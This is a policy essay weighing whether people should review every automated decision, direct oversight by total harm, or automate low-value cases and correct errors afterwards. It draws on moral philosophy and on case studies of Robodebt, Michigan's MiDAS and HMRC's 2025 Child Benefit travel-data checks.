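A cap works best when the decider starts the process, as in a benefits investigation, and badly when people ask the decider for something. An employer that can review only 900 applications would have to close the vacancy after the 900th, and neither a person nor a machine would consider anyone who applied later. On a platform, a cap on removals leaves more scams and threats online. In both cases, the cap harms people who never see a reviewer. A cap also gives reviewers time, but it doesn't give them the courage to overrule the system, which the doctors in the pain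 relief case lacked.

The other reply is to review only adverse decisions and let software approve people on its own, which the White House was willing to allow. This can save an enormous amount. In the example of the 100,000 payments, the system stops only 2,000. Reviewing those costs £10,000 instead of £500,000 and prevents the same £180,000 of losses. (It would miss any favourable decision that was too low, such as a payment approved at half the right amount, unless the agency counted that as adverse.)

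The same approach looks feasible for Medicaid and CHIP. States dropped about 1.2 million people in March 2026. Reviewing each case for 20 minutes would take 400,000 hours, or about 2,500 full-time staff across the country. That is a lot of staff, but these decisions affect people's health cover, and most of the people dropped lost it for procedural reasons, which a phone call can sometimes fix.

Reviewing only adverse decisions saves almost nothing in hiring, because nearly every decision is adverse. A company with 10,000 applications for 100 roles would still have 9,900 rejections to review. At five minutes each, that is 825 hours, or about eight hours for each person it hires. Many employers could afford this, and when they call it unaffordable they probably mean that reviewing the rejected applicants isn't worth eight hours per hire to them. A recruiter might not still be reading carefully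 by the 5,000th CV, though.

Reviewing every decision is least practical in content moderation. Platforms in the EU record about 21 million restrictions a day, and spending one minute on each would keep roughly 44,000 people busy full time. Limiting review to decisions that seriously affect someone would help only if platforms could tell which ones those are. Disabling a small trader's account probably qualifies, while delisting one product among hundreds of millions probably doesn't. The White House wanted review in proportion to a system's potential effect on people's rights, opportunities and access. That principle is sensible, but a platform applying it would still need some way to identify the serious restrictions before a person had looked at them.

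## The case for directing oversight by total harm

An organization that can't have a person read every adverse decision has to choose what its reviewers check. Several legal scholars would assign them wherever they can prevent the most total harm, even if each person affected stands to lose only a little. In practice, this usually means checking the system, including its rules, data and cut-offs, more than individual cases.

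Robodebt averaged annual income, which produced false debts for people whose earnings had fluctuated. Someone checking the method needed to find that fault only once, whereas an officer reading the letters one at a time would have met it in thousands of files.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 wrongly stopped payments in the earlier example come from one faulty data field, which an analyst could find and fix for £10,000. Reviewing the 2,000 stopped payments also costs £10,000. The reviewers save claimants £180,000 and the fix saves only £120,000, but the fix saves that amount again every time the agency runs its checks, while the agency has to pay the reviewers each time. If the agency can afford only one of these, once, it should choose the fix. With more money it should do both, because the fix still leaves 600 payments wrongly stopped.

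### Systems instead of single cases

Evelyn Douek makes this argument about online platforms in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). She objects to the common picture of a platform as a court, where moderators apply rules to one post after another and users can appeal. Lawmakers who accept that picture give users more notice, explanations and appeals. Douek calls the result "accountability theatre", because platforms make many of the most important choices before anyone has posted anything.

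One such choice is which mistakes to prefer. When Facebook tried to enforce a ban on mask advertisements early in the pandemic, it also took down volunteer mask makers, Douek told Hendrix (2022) in *The Sunday Show*. Facebook could have restored the volunteers one by one, but it would still have had to choose between letting more counterfeit masks through and removing more honest volunteers. Douek's *Governing Online Speech* (2021) traces how platforms moved from treating each post as a right that overrides other interests to balancing interests across the whole system.

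She also thinks appeals give a lopsided view of moderation mistakes. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that hears appeals against the company's decisions, reported about 20 appeals from people whose own posts had been removed for every one from someone who wanted another person's post removed. People care more about their own posts, so the ratio doesn't show that Facebook is 20 times worse at taking posts down than at leaving them up. Someone frightened by a threatening post may never file anything, but a count of total harm would include them.

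Douek would have platforms publish yearly plans, submit to audits, and keep the staff who enforce the rules separate from the lobbyists and growth teams who might pressure them. Kate Klonick, in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replies that scholars had been describing moderation as a system for years, and that setting systems against individual rights puts hard-won protections at risk. Her second objection has merit, because individual cases are part of the system and a run of odd complaints is often how anyone finds out that a rule is faulty. Douek accepts that a single error can be an early warning, but she doesn't think correcting it makes the platform accountable.

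Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman apply the same reasoning to complaints in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024). YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. They argue that a large, badly paid workforce told to look at every contested removal would mostly rubber-stamp the decisions. They would rather have a smaller team of well-trained experts study representative samples and feed the corrections back into the software.

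*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the fullest proposal for government. Green thinks rules requiring human oversight of algorithms let agencies adopt bad systems and then blame the junior staff who operate them. He wants an agency's leaders to show in writing, before they use a system, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, that the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, and that any planned human oversight has been shown to work in experiments. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts already requires its city council's approval before a department uses surveillance technology.

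Green judges whether a decision suits an algorithm by how much discretion the decision needs and how far the evidence supports trusting the algorithm. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, software can do most of the work, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. If it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. Checking a claimant's income against a limit would probably fall in the first group, and judging whether a claimant "needs" home care in the second.

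He doesn't rank systems by total harm, though. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, whatever their total harm. He also limits the procedure to high-stakes applications, so an agency that stops millions of £60 payments might avoid it by arguing that £60 is a small sum. Anyone who accepts the total-harm view would base that threshold on the effects of the whole system.

### Harms too small to notice

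Much of the moral argument comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Shrader-Frechette (1987) sets out and then criticises in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button. No single press makes the victim's pain noticeably worse, but together they cause severe pain. Parfit thinks each torturer still acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together do harm, even if no one can feel the difference it makes.

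Parfit uses the example of a water cart to argue that pain can ease or worsen by amounts that nobody notices. Soldiers fill the cart a pint at a time for 1,000 wounded men, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to feel. If an amount too small to feel could not ease a man's thirst, then no single pint would ease it. A man given a full pint would be as thirsty as if he had been given a tenth of one, which is absurd.

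Most mistakes in the four fields are easy to notice, such as one that loses somebody £300. The closest match to the torturers is probably in hiring. Suppose 200 employers use one scoring tool and it wrongly marks the same applicant "low". Each rejection does her little harm, because there are 199 other employers, but together the rejections keep her out of work for a year.

Shrader-Frechette agrees with Parfit's conclusion but thinks his examples are too simple. In real cases it is hard to know which other acts have taken place, or how much blame each person should bear, and those responsible use this to avoid paying. She cites about 400,000 American servicemen exposed to fallout from nuclear tests. Thousands of them or their survivors blamed the tests for injuries and deaths, and courts awarded benefits to ten. She suggests asking whether an act raises somebody's risk of harm. This question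 suits automated decisions because a sampling audit estimates that risk.

Courts can sometimes divide the blame without tracing each injury. In a Michigan case over the drug DES, nobody could establish which manufacturer's pills had harmed which victim, so the court held each company liable in proportion to its market share. A court could in principle treat the 200 employers the same way. Philosophers might still disagree about whether the employers had done wrong. *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects Parfit's account and argues that what matters in such cases is people's intentions, and the employers presumably intend no harm. An agency that sends every letter itself has a much weaker excuse, because it causes all of the harm.

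However, Parfit's examples show only that small effects on one person add up. Every victim of the torturers ends up in severe pain, and every wounded man ends up with a useful amount of water. The total-harm view requires that small losses to a million different people add up too.

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described a different problem, which he called the tyranny of small decisions. If a hundred consumers each choose one option and the market changes greatly as a result, they wouldn't necessarily have voted for that change (Futility Closet, *A Closed Road*, 2016). Human review can disappear this way. A manager drops it for one kind of case, then another, and each step passes the cost rule, but nobody asks the public whether it wants a system in which no one reads refusals. Claimants contribute too, when each one decides that £20 isn't worth an afternoon on the phone. Kahn's argument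 supports Green's public approval more directly than it supports adding up losses, because it concerns who got to choose.

### One grave loss against many small ones

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man, Jones, trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful shocks. To free him now, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks it should do so however many people are watching. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, his theory, contractualism, treats morality as a matter of what people owe each other as equals. A principle has to be acceptable to each person, so Scanlon compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately instead of adding the viewers' complaints together, and no viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's.

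Directing reviewers by total harm can put many small losses ahead of one severe loss. Suppose a platform's reviewers can either save one trader from losing a £20,000 business or restore 10,000 holiday photos, each worth £3 to its owner. The photos are worth £30,000 in total, so the total-harm rule sends the reviewers to the photos, which seems wrong to many people.

Later writers have looked for a middle position, called limited aggregation. Alex Voorhoeve, in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), lets smaller losses count against a larger one only if they are serious enough in comparison. On his view, enough lost legs might outweigh a death, but no number of sore throats would. By contrast, *Defence Against Parfit’s Torturers* suggests that a person about to inflict a tiny harm on each of very many people might sometimes be liable to be killed to prevent it, which is hard to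 explain if tiny harms to different people never add up.

Many oversight decisions don't raise this dispute because the losses on each side are similar. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, argues that when the harms are equal we should save the larger number, since each extra person's claim is as strong as anyone else's. An agency choosing between preventing 400 wrong stops and preventing 600 can accept this argument and still agree with Scanlon about Jones. The dispute matters when an agency would move reviewers from grave losses to trivial ones.

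Planners also decide before anyone knows who will lose. Suppose that prior review would cut each claimant's chance of a wrong stop from 1% to 0.4%, and that fixing the system for the same money would cut it to 0.2%. Every claimant then has reason to prefer the fix, so justifying it doesn't require adding up losses across people. (Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) uses a related argument about risk to reject limited aggregation altogether.) But this reason holds for everyone only if their chances are roughly equal. If the remaining errors all fall on people with irregular pay, those people might have been safer with prior review, and they can still object to the fix.

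Weighting losses by the person's means also helps. A decider could count a £60 cut 3.75 times as heavily for a household on £800 a month as for one on £3,000, in line with their incomes. If the trader's loss counted four times over, it would come to £80,000 and exceed the total for the 10,000 photos. About 27,000 photos would still outweigh it, because weighting only changes how many small losses it takes to outweigh a large one.

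A floor guarantees everyone a minimum of individual protection regardless of total harm, and the remaining oversight goes where it prevents the most harm. Under the floor Griffin and Stallman propose for platforms, someone who loses an account entirely should normally be able to appeal to a person and communicate with them properly, but someone whose comment the platform hid would not get the same review.

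In *The New Due Process* (2026), Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer want the US state courts that handle evictions, debts and child support in bulk to monitor their own error rates, but also to guarantee each person at least a hearing before a neutral decision-maker. They argue that better average accuracy can't replace the chance to tell your own story and decide what to contest. Their case for monitoring draws on Jerry Mashaw, who wrote in 1974 that agencies owe people good management as well as hearings. The Social Security Administration does something like this when it samples benefit decisions at random and uses the results to guide training.

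System-wide safeguards can improve individual hearings at little cost. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), a father behind on child support had spent twelve months in jail after a hearing that never established whether he could pay. The Supreme Court did not require the state to give him a lawyer, but it held that the procedure was inadequate. It listed safeguards that would have helped, including telling him that his ability to pay was the critical issue and using a form to ask about his finances. A court system has to design that form only once, and it makes every later hearing more useful.

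The hard part is deciding where to set the floor for guaranteed review. If it covers only lost homes and lost accounts, a claimant who falls £60 short on rent gets no guaranteed review. If it covers every serious adverse decision, the proposal barely differs from the view that a person should review all such decisions, and the cost problem returns.

### Who estimates the harm

If oversight were directed by total harm, the decision-maker would often supply the estimates that determine how closely it is watched, which is a good reason for suspicion. Meta's ranking of posts for review, for example, mostly leaves out the loss to the people who posted them.

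From 1998, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, picked 5% of appeals at random for an extra check by an elite group of attorneys, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*. When the attorneys found a legal error in a draft decision, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) examined nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016 and found that the programme had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Because the Board chose the cases at random, this result is unlikely to be due to the checked cases being harder.

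Ho and colleagues found from internal records that this was probably by design, because meeting the Board's target for "accuracy" worked against correcting errors. An office that reports the share of drafts without errors looks better when its checkers call fewer things errors. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to give Congress "the appearance of accuracy".

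The result also counts against case-by-case review, since skilled attorneys were reading individual drafts before they became final. But it is also the best evidence for a reply. The researchers could expose the programme's failings because the Board had selected cases at random and courts outside its control decided the later appeals. A decision-maker that had to select cases at random, submit to outside judgment and hand over the data would find it much harder to overrate its own decisions. Ames and colleagues recommend combining outside intervention, oversight by the people with a stake in the decisions, and internal management. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has since examined how the Board measures the quality of its decisions and whether it uses evidence to assess its own checks.

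Daphne Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, doubts that any number of rules and procedures can make online behaviour calculable. Her doubt seems fair for precise totals of the harm from insults or lost photos, but less of a problem for stopped payments, where the agency already knows the amount.

Harm estimates are easier to put under outside control in benefits programs than on platforms. A legislature can order an agency to publish its estimates and take public comments on them. The EU's Digital Services Act already makes the largest platforms assess the systemic risks they create, but Douek thinks the US Constitution would stop the government from setting a platform's error rate or telling it which kind of mistake to prefer. An American regulator could perhaps check whether a platform was following its own plan, but the platform would still decide how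 much a wrongly removed post counts.

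## The case for automating cheap decisions and correcting errors afterwards

Human review before a decision makes everyone wait, including people whose claims are in order. Supporters of a third view would let software decide low-value, reversible cases at once, and would put effort into testing the software and correcting its mistakes quickly. They accept that it will make mistakes, but they think hurried caseworkers make at least as many, and that prompt correction makes the software's mistakes tolerable.

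The fullest legal argument for a similar position concerns government decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) looked for a principle that would give people a general right to have a person decide their case, and didn't find one. He considered accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and the wider effects on society. On the social effects, he grants that software makes it cheaper for a state to use its powers, so it may use them more, and that requiring a person would slow it down. But he doubts that scattered individuals could use such a right to shift the balance of power. He takes fifty years of procedural rights in criminal cases as evidence that states find other ways to apply pressure.

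Instead, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry performance standards. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality, though he says somebody still has to work out what that requires. He thought many of the tools governments were using in 2020 were highly flawed. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

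Huq would keep software out of ethical judgments and any decision where there is too little past data or nothing measurable to predict. In the introduction to *A Right to a Human Decision*, he counts welfare and hiring decisions as suitable for automation, but he also says employers should abandon machine evaluation if no good measure tracks job performance. That is a serious problem for hiring, because an employer usually sees the job performance only of people it hired. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object more broadly that automated decisions rely on whatever is easy to quantify, which changes the decision itself. If "can she work?" becomes "did she earn anything last year?", accuracy on the second question may be poor evidence of accuracy on the first.

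### Speed and access

Suppose 1,000 people who qualify for a benefit each wait six weeks for a caseworker who never makes a mistake. Together they wait 6,000 weeks. Software could decide the same day but would wrongly refuse 50 of them. If 25 of those object and get their money after two weeks, and the other 25 give up and go without it for a year, the total time without the benefit is 50 + 1,300, or 1,350 weeks, less than a quarter of the total with the caseworker.

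The comparison is less one-sided if the people who wait eventually get their arrears, because receiving six weeks' money late is usually much better than never receiving it. If a week's delay is a fifth as bad as permanently losing a week's money, the caseworker's total falls to 1,200 weeks and the software's to 1,310, which is about even. The software's harm also falls almost entirely on 25 people.

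Requiring a person to review every application can make small loans unprofitable. A lender that earns £5 on a loan and pays £5 to have someone read each application breaks even on the loans it makes and loses £5 on each application it refuses. It would probably stop offering loans that size, leaving some borrowers with worse options.

Huq tentatively adds that welfare recipients might find it less humiliating to deal with software than with an official. The trade association techUK's *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) promises faster public services, and gives the example of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where software that sorts and digitises letters cut turnaround time by 90%. This example is good evidence for automating paperwork, but not much evidence for letting software refuse claims.

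### Consistency

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes doctors who give identical patients different diagnoses, and officials whose decisions depend on the time of day. The book calls this unwanted variation noise. A reviewer at Econlib notes that it also finds noise in lending and hiring. Huq cites a study of asylum decisions in which the relevant facts explained only about a third of the outcomes.

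A formula gives the same output every time it gets the same input. In an earlier article, also called *Noise*, Kahneman argued that this lets even simple, imperfect formulas beat professionals. (Large language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a decider that uses one doesn't get this advantage automatically.)

Consistency is a disadvantage when the formula is wrong. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of eligible claimants at random, someone they refuse can reapply with a 95% chance of success. If a formula wrongly refuses everyone with irregular pay, who also make up 5% of eligible claimants, reapplying won't help them. The chance that an eligible claimant who applies twice is wrongly refused both times is 1 in 400 with the caseworkers and 1 in 20 with the formula.

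### Faults that someone can find and fix

The formula's mistakes at least follow a pattern. A tester who suspects that irregular pay is the problem can rerun a refused claim with regular pay and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can do this reliably with a caseworker, who may remember the file or be in a better mood. Huq thinks the key question is whether a machine's flaws are easier to find and remedy than a person's. He wants the law to encourage improvement, which a right to a human decision could block.

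His best example comes from Flint, Michigan. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using a highly effective tool for identifying defective water pipes and went back to human judgement. It then found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Deciding where to dig is easier to automate than deciding whether someone "needs" home care, because anyone can check the result of a dig.

Someone still has to look for the fault, and an employer that loses nothing when its software rejects a good applicant has little reason to run the test. Huq thinks individual complaints are too erratic to rely on and suggests frequent audits, a position close to Green's and Douek's. The main difference is that Huq first asks whether the software is good enough to use, while proponents of the total-harm view also ask where another hour of review would do the most good.

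### Reviewers for the hard cases

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims a week, each takes 20 minutes to read, and staff have 250 hours. They can read 750, so the backlog grows by 250 a week. If software settles 700 clear claims, staff can review the other 300 more thoroughly, spending 50 minutes on each instead of 20.

The agency could also cut staff time to 100 hours and leave the 300 hard cases with 20 minutes each, as before. The backlog would still be gone, and the agency would spend less. TikTok's shrinking moderation staff suggests that organizations don't always reinvest what they save, so this argument depends on an enforceable commitment to do so.

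Ministers gave a related reason for the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which loosened the rules on automated decisions. Baroness Jones, the minister who introduced the bill in the Lords, said organisations didn't know when they could let software decide alone, and that this led to "hollow attempts at token human involvement", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024). If the choice really is between nominal review and open automation with a right to complain, open automation is better, because the affected person at least knows what happened and whom to ask. The Act requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions, let them challenge the result and bring in a person if asked, according to the government's summary, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

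The government also expected economic gains. DSIT's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), the official impact assessment, puts the Act's net benefit at about £10.6 billion over ten years. That figure covers the whole Act, including a digital map of underground pipes and cables, so it doesn't show how much automated decisions are worth.

*For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, a Civil Service World article critical of the bill, agreed that having a person involved doesn't guarantee fairness. It objected that the government kept the stricter rule only for decisions based on sensitive data, rather than basing it on how a decision affects someone.

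### Approving and refusing

People who are comfortable with automatic approvals often object to automatic refusals. Ministers' examples of when someone should be able to ask for human review are refusals. In the 2023 debate on an earlier bill, one minister cited a person denied a loan (Parallel Parliament, *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate*). Another minister, Chris Bryant, gave Big Issue the example of a driver turned down for car insurance. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the preamble to the EU's data protection law also lists "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as a decision with a significant effect.

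The decider usually bears the loss from a wrong approval, and it has the records, staff and motive to look for the error. A wrong refusal harms the affected person, who has to notice it, prove it and wait for a correction.

Automating only the approvals also keeps most of the gain in speed. In the example of the 1,000 eligible claimants, the software could pay 950 people the same day and pass the other 50 to caseworkers. Even if those 50 still waited six weeks, the total would be 300 weeks, against 1,350 when the software also refuses people, and nobody would lose a year's money. This costs more than full automation because caseworkers would have to read the claims from people who don't qualify. For benefits, it still looks like the best version of the view, and it is roughly what Försäkringskassan does.

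Approvals can also cause harm. A borrower may get a loan she can't repay, and a claimant may spend an overpayment that the agency later demands back. A platform that approves a scam advert hurts the people who see it. In hiring, approvals can't be separated from refusals, because shortlisting some applicants means refusing the rest. techUK counts "initial credit eligibility checks" as low-risk, but an applicant who fails one may not see much difference between that and a refused loan.

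### What has to be true

When the decider corrects some mistakes afterwards, L, the loss from an error in the cost rule, becomes an average across corrected and uncorrected errors. In the earlier example, L was £105, and prior review saved money when more than 7.9% of decisions were wrong. Suppose a corrected mistake costs only £30, including the person's trouble and the decider's work. If the decider corrects 40% of mistakes, the average loss is 0.4 × £30 + 0.6 × £105, or £75.

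| Share of mistakes corrected afterwards | Average loss per mistake | Prior review pays above this error rate (all decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £105.00 | 7.9% |
| 10% | £97.50 | 8.5% |
| 40% | £75.00 | 11.1% |
| 90% | £37.50 | 22.2% |

If the decider corrects 90% of its mistakes, it can skip prior review at error rates that would otherwise be far too high. If it corrects only 10%, a complaints process barely raises the error rate it can accept. The case for correcting errors afterwards therefore depends on facts about each system, all of which the decider could check.

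Errors have to be rare, particularly among refusals. Auditing a sample of refusals can measure how often they are wrong. Staff can also decide the same cases without seeing the software's answers, which shows whether people would have done better. Huq cites studies suggesting that prediction software could greatly improve on human judgement in bail and medical decisions, though he calls the bail result ambiguous.

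The affected person has to be able to see the error. Lord Holmes, in *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, his record of the Lords debate, asked how people could assert their rights if they didn't know that software had played any part. Lucy Purdon of Mozilla similarly objected in Verdict that the UK's change shifts the burden of noticing onto users. Knowing about the software isn't enough either. A claimant knows her own income and can often tell that a refusal is wrong, whereas one of 9,900 rejected job applicants usually can't. An auditor could test this by finding people whom the system wrongly refused and asking whether they had noticed the error.

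The error has to be easy to reverse for the person affected as well as for the decider. A platform can restore a post in seconds, but if the post advertised last Saturday's concert, the loss is permanent. The test is how long a correction takes, how many hours the person affected spends on it and how much of the loss remains. Jones wrote in a letter during the bill's passage that the person who steps in should be competent and have the authority to correct a wrongful outcome.

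Corrections also have to be right. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq points out that appeals can increase errors, for example if wealthy parents persuade reviewers to raise grades that were correctly low. Suppose 50 of 1,000 low grades are wrong, and reviewers raise 10 of those along with 30 that were right. The number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 70. Huq therefore wants reviewers to examine the whole tool as well as single cases.

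Finally, errors must not be concentrated in one group. If 1% of decisions are wrong at random and everyone faces ten decisions, only about 4 people in 1,000 will suffer two or more errors. If an auditor finds 20 in 1,000, the errors are probably not random. Even techUK, which supported the bill, accepts that AI can amplify existing inequalities and that people need a right to human review of significant decisions.

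### Where the three views part

Supporters of prior review, of oversight by total harm and of correction afterwards disagree about six things:

1. How much harm small errors add up to. People who favour correction afterwards expect the total to be modest, while people who direct oversight by total harm expect some systems to do enormous damage £60 at a time.
2. Whether errors fall repeatedly on the same people. If they do, a low average error rate is little comfort, and the losses stop being small.
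3. Whether human reviewers catch the errors. Prior review is worth its price only if reviewers notice mistakes and overrule the software.
4. Whether appeals can replace review. Correction afterwards fails if most people with a good case never object.
5. Which decisions the law should protect. A legal threshold based on the effect on one person can miss a system that takes a little from a million people.
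6. Whether anyone can measure total harm well enough to assign oversight by it, given that the decider often holds the data and has reasons to prefer a low figure.

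## How much harm small errors added up to in three benefit programmes

Three benefit programmes have produced enough records to attempt a partial count of the harm from small errors. In each, an agency compared benefit claims with another organisation's data, dropped a check that its staff used to make, and contacted far more people than before. Under Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, the agencies demanded money back. The UK's tax authority stopped people's payments until they proved that they still lived in the country.

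### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Before Robodebt, Australia's welfare agency already matched tax records against recipients' declared income, but a mismatch didn't create a debt. According to barnoldlaw (2023), a legal blog, a mismatch could lead to a manual review, and officers picked the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. In 2015 the government adopted an automated version as a budget measure, to recover overpayments made since 2010. By the run-up to Christmas 2016, according to LSJ, a law magazine, the agency was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, about the number of cases its officers used to investigate in a year.

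Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Because officers no longer collected payslips, the agency estimated this by dividing the year's income from tax records by 26, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains. If the estimate was higher than the income the person had reported, the system raised a debt.

Suppose a shop assistant earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then loses her job. From January to June she claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and truthfully reports no earnings. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight should get only A$50. The system therefore calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights,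 and bills her for A$5,850 that she does not owe.

Averaging is reliable only for someone who earns the same amount all year, and people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year don't.

Published counts of the people affected by Robodebt differ by more than 90,000, mainly because they count different groups. Information Age gives 526,000 people who received debt notices, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts of about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. About 381,000 of them had paid A$751 million. The larger figures probably include people whose debts were based on payslips or bank statements, while the court counted only debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The "400,000-plus"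 in Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* is a count of debts, and one person could have several.

The average unlawful debt was about A$4,070, and people who made payments paid about A$1,970 on average. All the debts calculated by averaging were unlawful, because averaging alone couldn't prove that the money was owed. Nobody knows how many of the 433,000 people had been overpaid at all, because the agency never collected the evidence needed to tell.

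The Royal Commission noted that people borrowed money, used credit cards and drew down their pensions to pay. *Revealed*, in Canberra Daily, reports links between the scheme and a number of suicides.

Recipients and journalists had made the problem public by the end of 2016, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income couldn't establish a debt. The agency accepted those rulings but didn't change its method. In November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

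The New Daily (2023) puts the 2020 settlement at A$1.2 billion, made up of about A$721 million in refunds, A$398 million in cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation. Most of this was money the government should never have taken or demanded. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had found that the agency's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The commission estimated that the scheme, which was meant to save billions, had cost the government over half a billion dollars more than it brought in.

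### MiDAS, 2013 to 2015

Michigan's unemployment agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The state wanted to replace an ageing computer system, spend less on staff and catch more fraud. Agency staff had previously decided whether a mismatch between an employer's records and a worker's claim was fraud, but MiDAS could make that decision without them.

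When the software found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't reply within ten days, or gave an answer that the software treated as suspicious, it recorded a finding of fraud. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they were back at work. The software also sometimes spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt.

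A fraud finding cost a claimant much more than an ordinary overpayment. Michigan could demand the money back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a disputed US$1,000 could become a US$5,000 debt before interest. The state could collect the debt from wages and tax refunds.

The best-known figure about MiDAS is that it was wrong 93% of the time. That covers 22,427 fraud findings which the software had made with no human involvement and which the agency re-examined in 2016. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them. The figure isn't the share of all unemployment claims that MiDAS got wrong, or even of all fraud findings. When the agency widened its review to 62,784 findings in 2017, the results were:

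| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Number | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

That is about 44,000 wrong findings. The number of people falsely accused is usually given as about 40,000.

Lawyers for unemployed workers sued in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings later that year. It refunded about US$21 million. Claimants who also wanted damages had to spend years establishing their right to sue the state, which the Michigan Supreme Court recognised only in 2022. The state then settled for US$20 million, to be shared by about 3,000 people.

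### HMRC's Child Benefit checks, 2025

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families in the UK. Parents generally lose it if they move abroad, but HMRC relies on them to report the move. In 2024 it ran a pilot that used airline passenger data from the Home Office to find parents who seemed to have left the country for 12 weeks or more. The best account of what followed is the National Audit Office's investigation, *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

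HMRC knew that the travel data recorded intended flights and that some people never boarded. So in the pilot, experienced staff first looked up each parent in PAYE, the payroll tax system. If the parent seemed to have kept working in the UK, staff dropped the case without contacting them. This cleared 527 of 4,183 matches. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, immediately suspending payments and asking for proof of residence.

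For the national rollout, HMRC had planned to use experienced staff from another benefit, but they weren't available, so it used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes some judgement, since a payment might be a pension or come from an employer abroad, and HMRC thought the payroll check was too complicated for beginners. At a workshop in May 2025, staff moved the check to the end of the process, after HMRC had already stopped the benefit payments. Nobody senior had to approve the change. John-Paul Marks, the head of HMRC, told MPs that the aim was to streamline the operation, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

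Two other changes made things worse. People who had travelled to most European countries now got a 14-page form with 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one. HMRC hadn't planned this and noticed only after the rollout had started.

HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025, most of them in the last five weeks. It suspended child benefit for people who had cancelled trips, or had flown out and come home by ferry. One family had turned back when their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Parents in Northern Ireland often came home through Dublin airport, which the data didn't cover. Of the 826 people HMRC investigated in Northern Ireland, 744 (90%) were eligible and had their payments wrongly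 suspended. The pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, too few to reveal the problem.

More and more parents phoned HMRC, journalists at The Detail and the Guardian took up their cases, and MPs asked questions. HMRC realised in mid-October that something was wrong. Within a few weeks it had stopped opening enquiries, run a simpler payroll check on the open cases, and begun letting people confirm by phone that they lived in the UK. It backdated payments for everyone it found eligible.

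### How many families HMRC got wrong

The published figures for wrongly suspended families range from 3,673 to 17,048. They are mostly counts of the same 23,794 enquiries:

| Date of count | Families confirmed eligible | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 3,673 | HMRC's first count, with most enquiries still open |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 (71%) | HMRC's count, which wrongly included cases it had never opened |
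| March 2026 | 13,700 (58%) | HMRC's corrected count |
| April 2026 | 14,156 (59%) | 8,829 confirmed after an enquiry, plus 5,327 cleared by the late payroll check |
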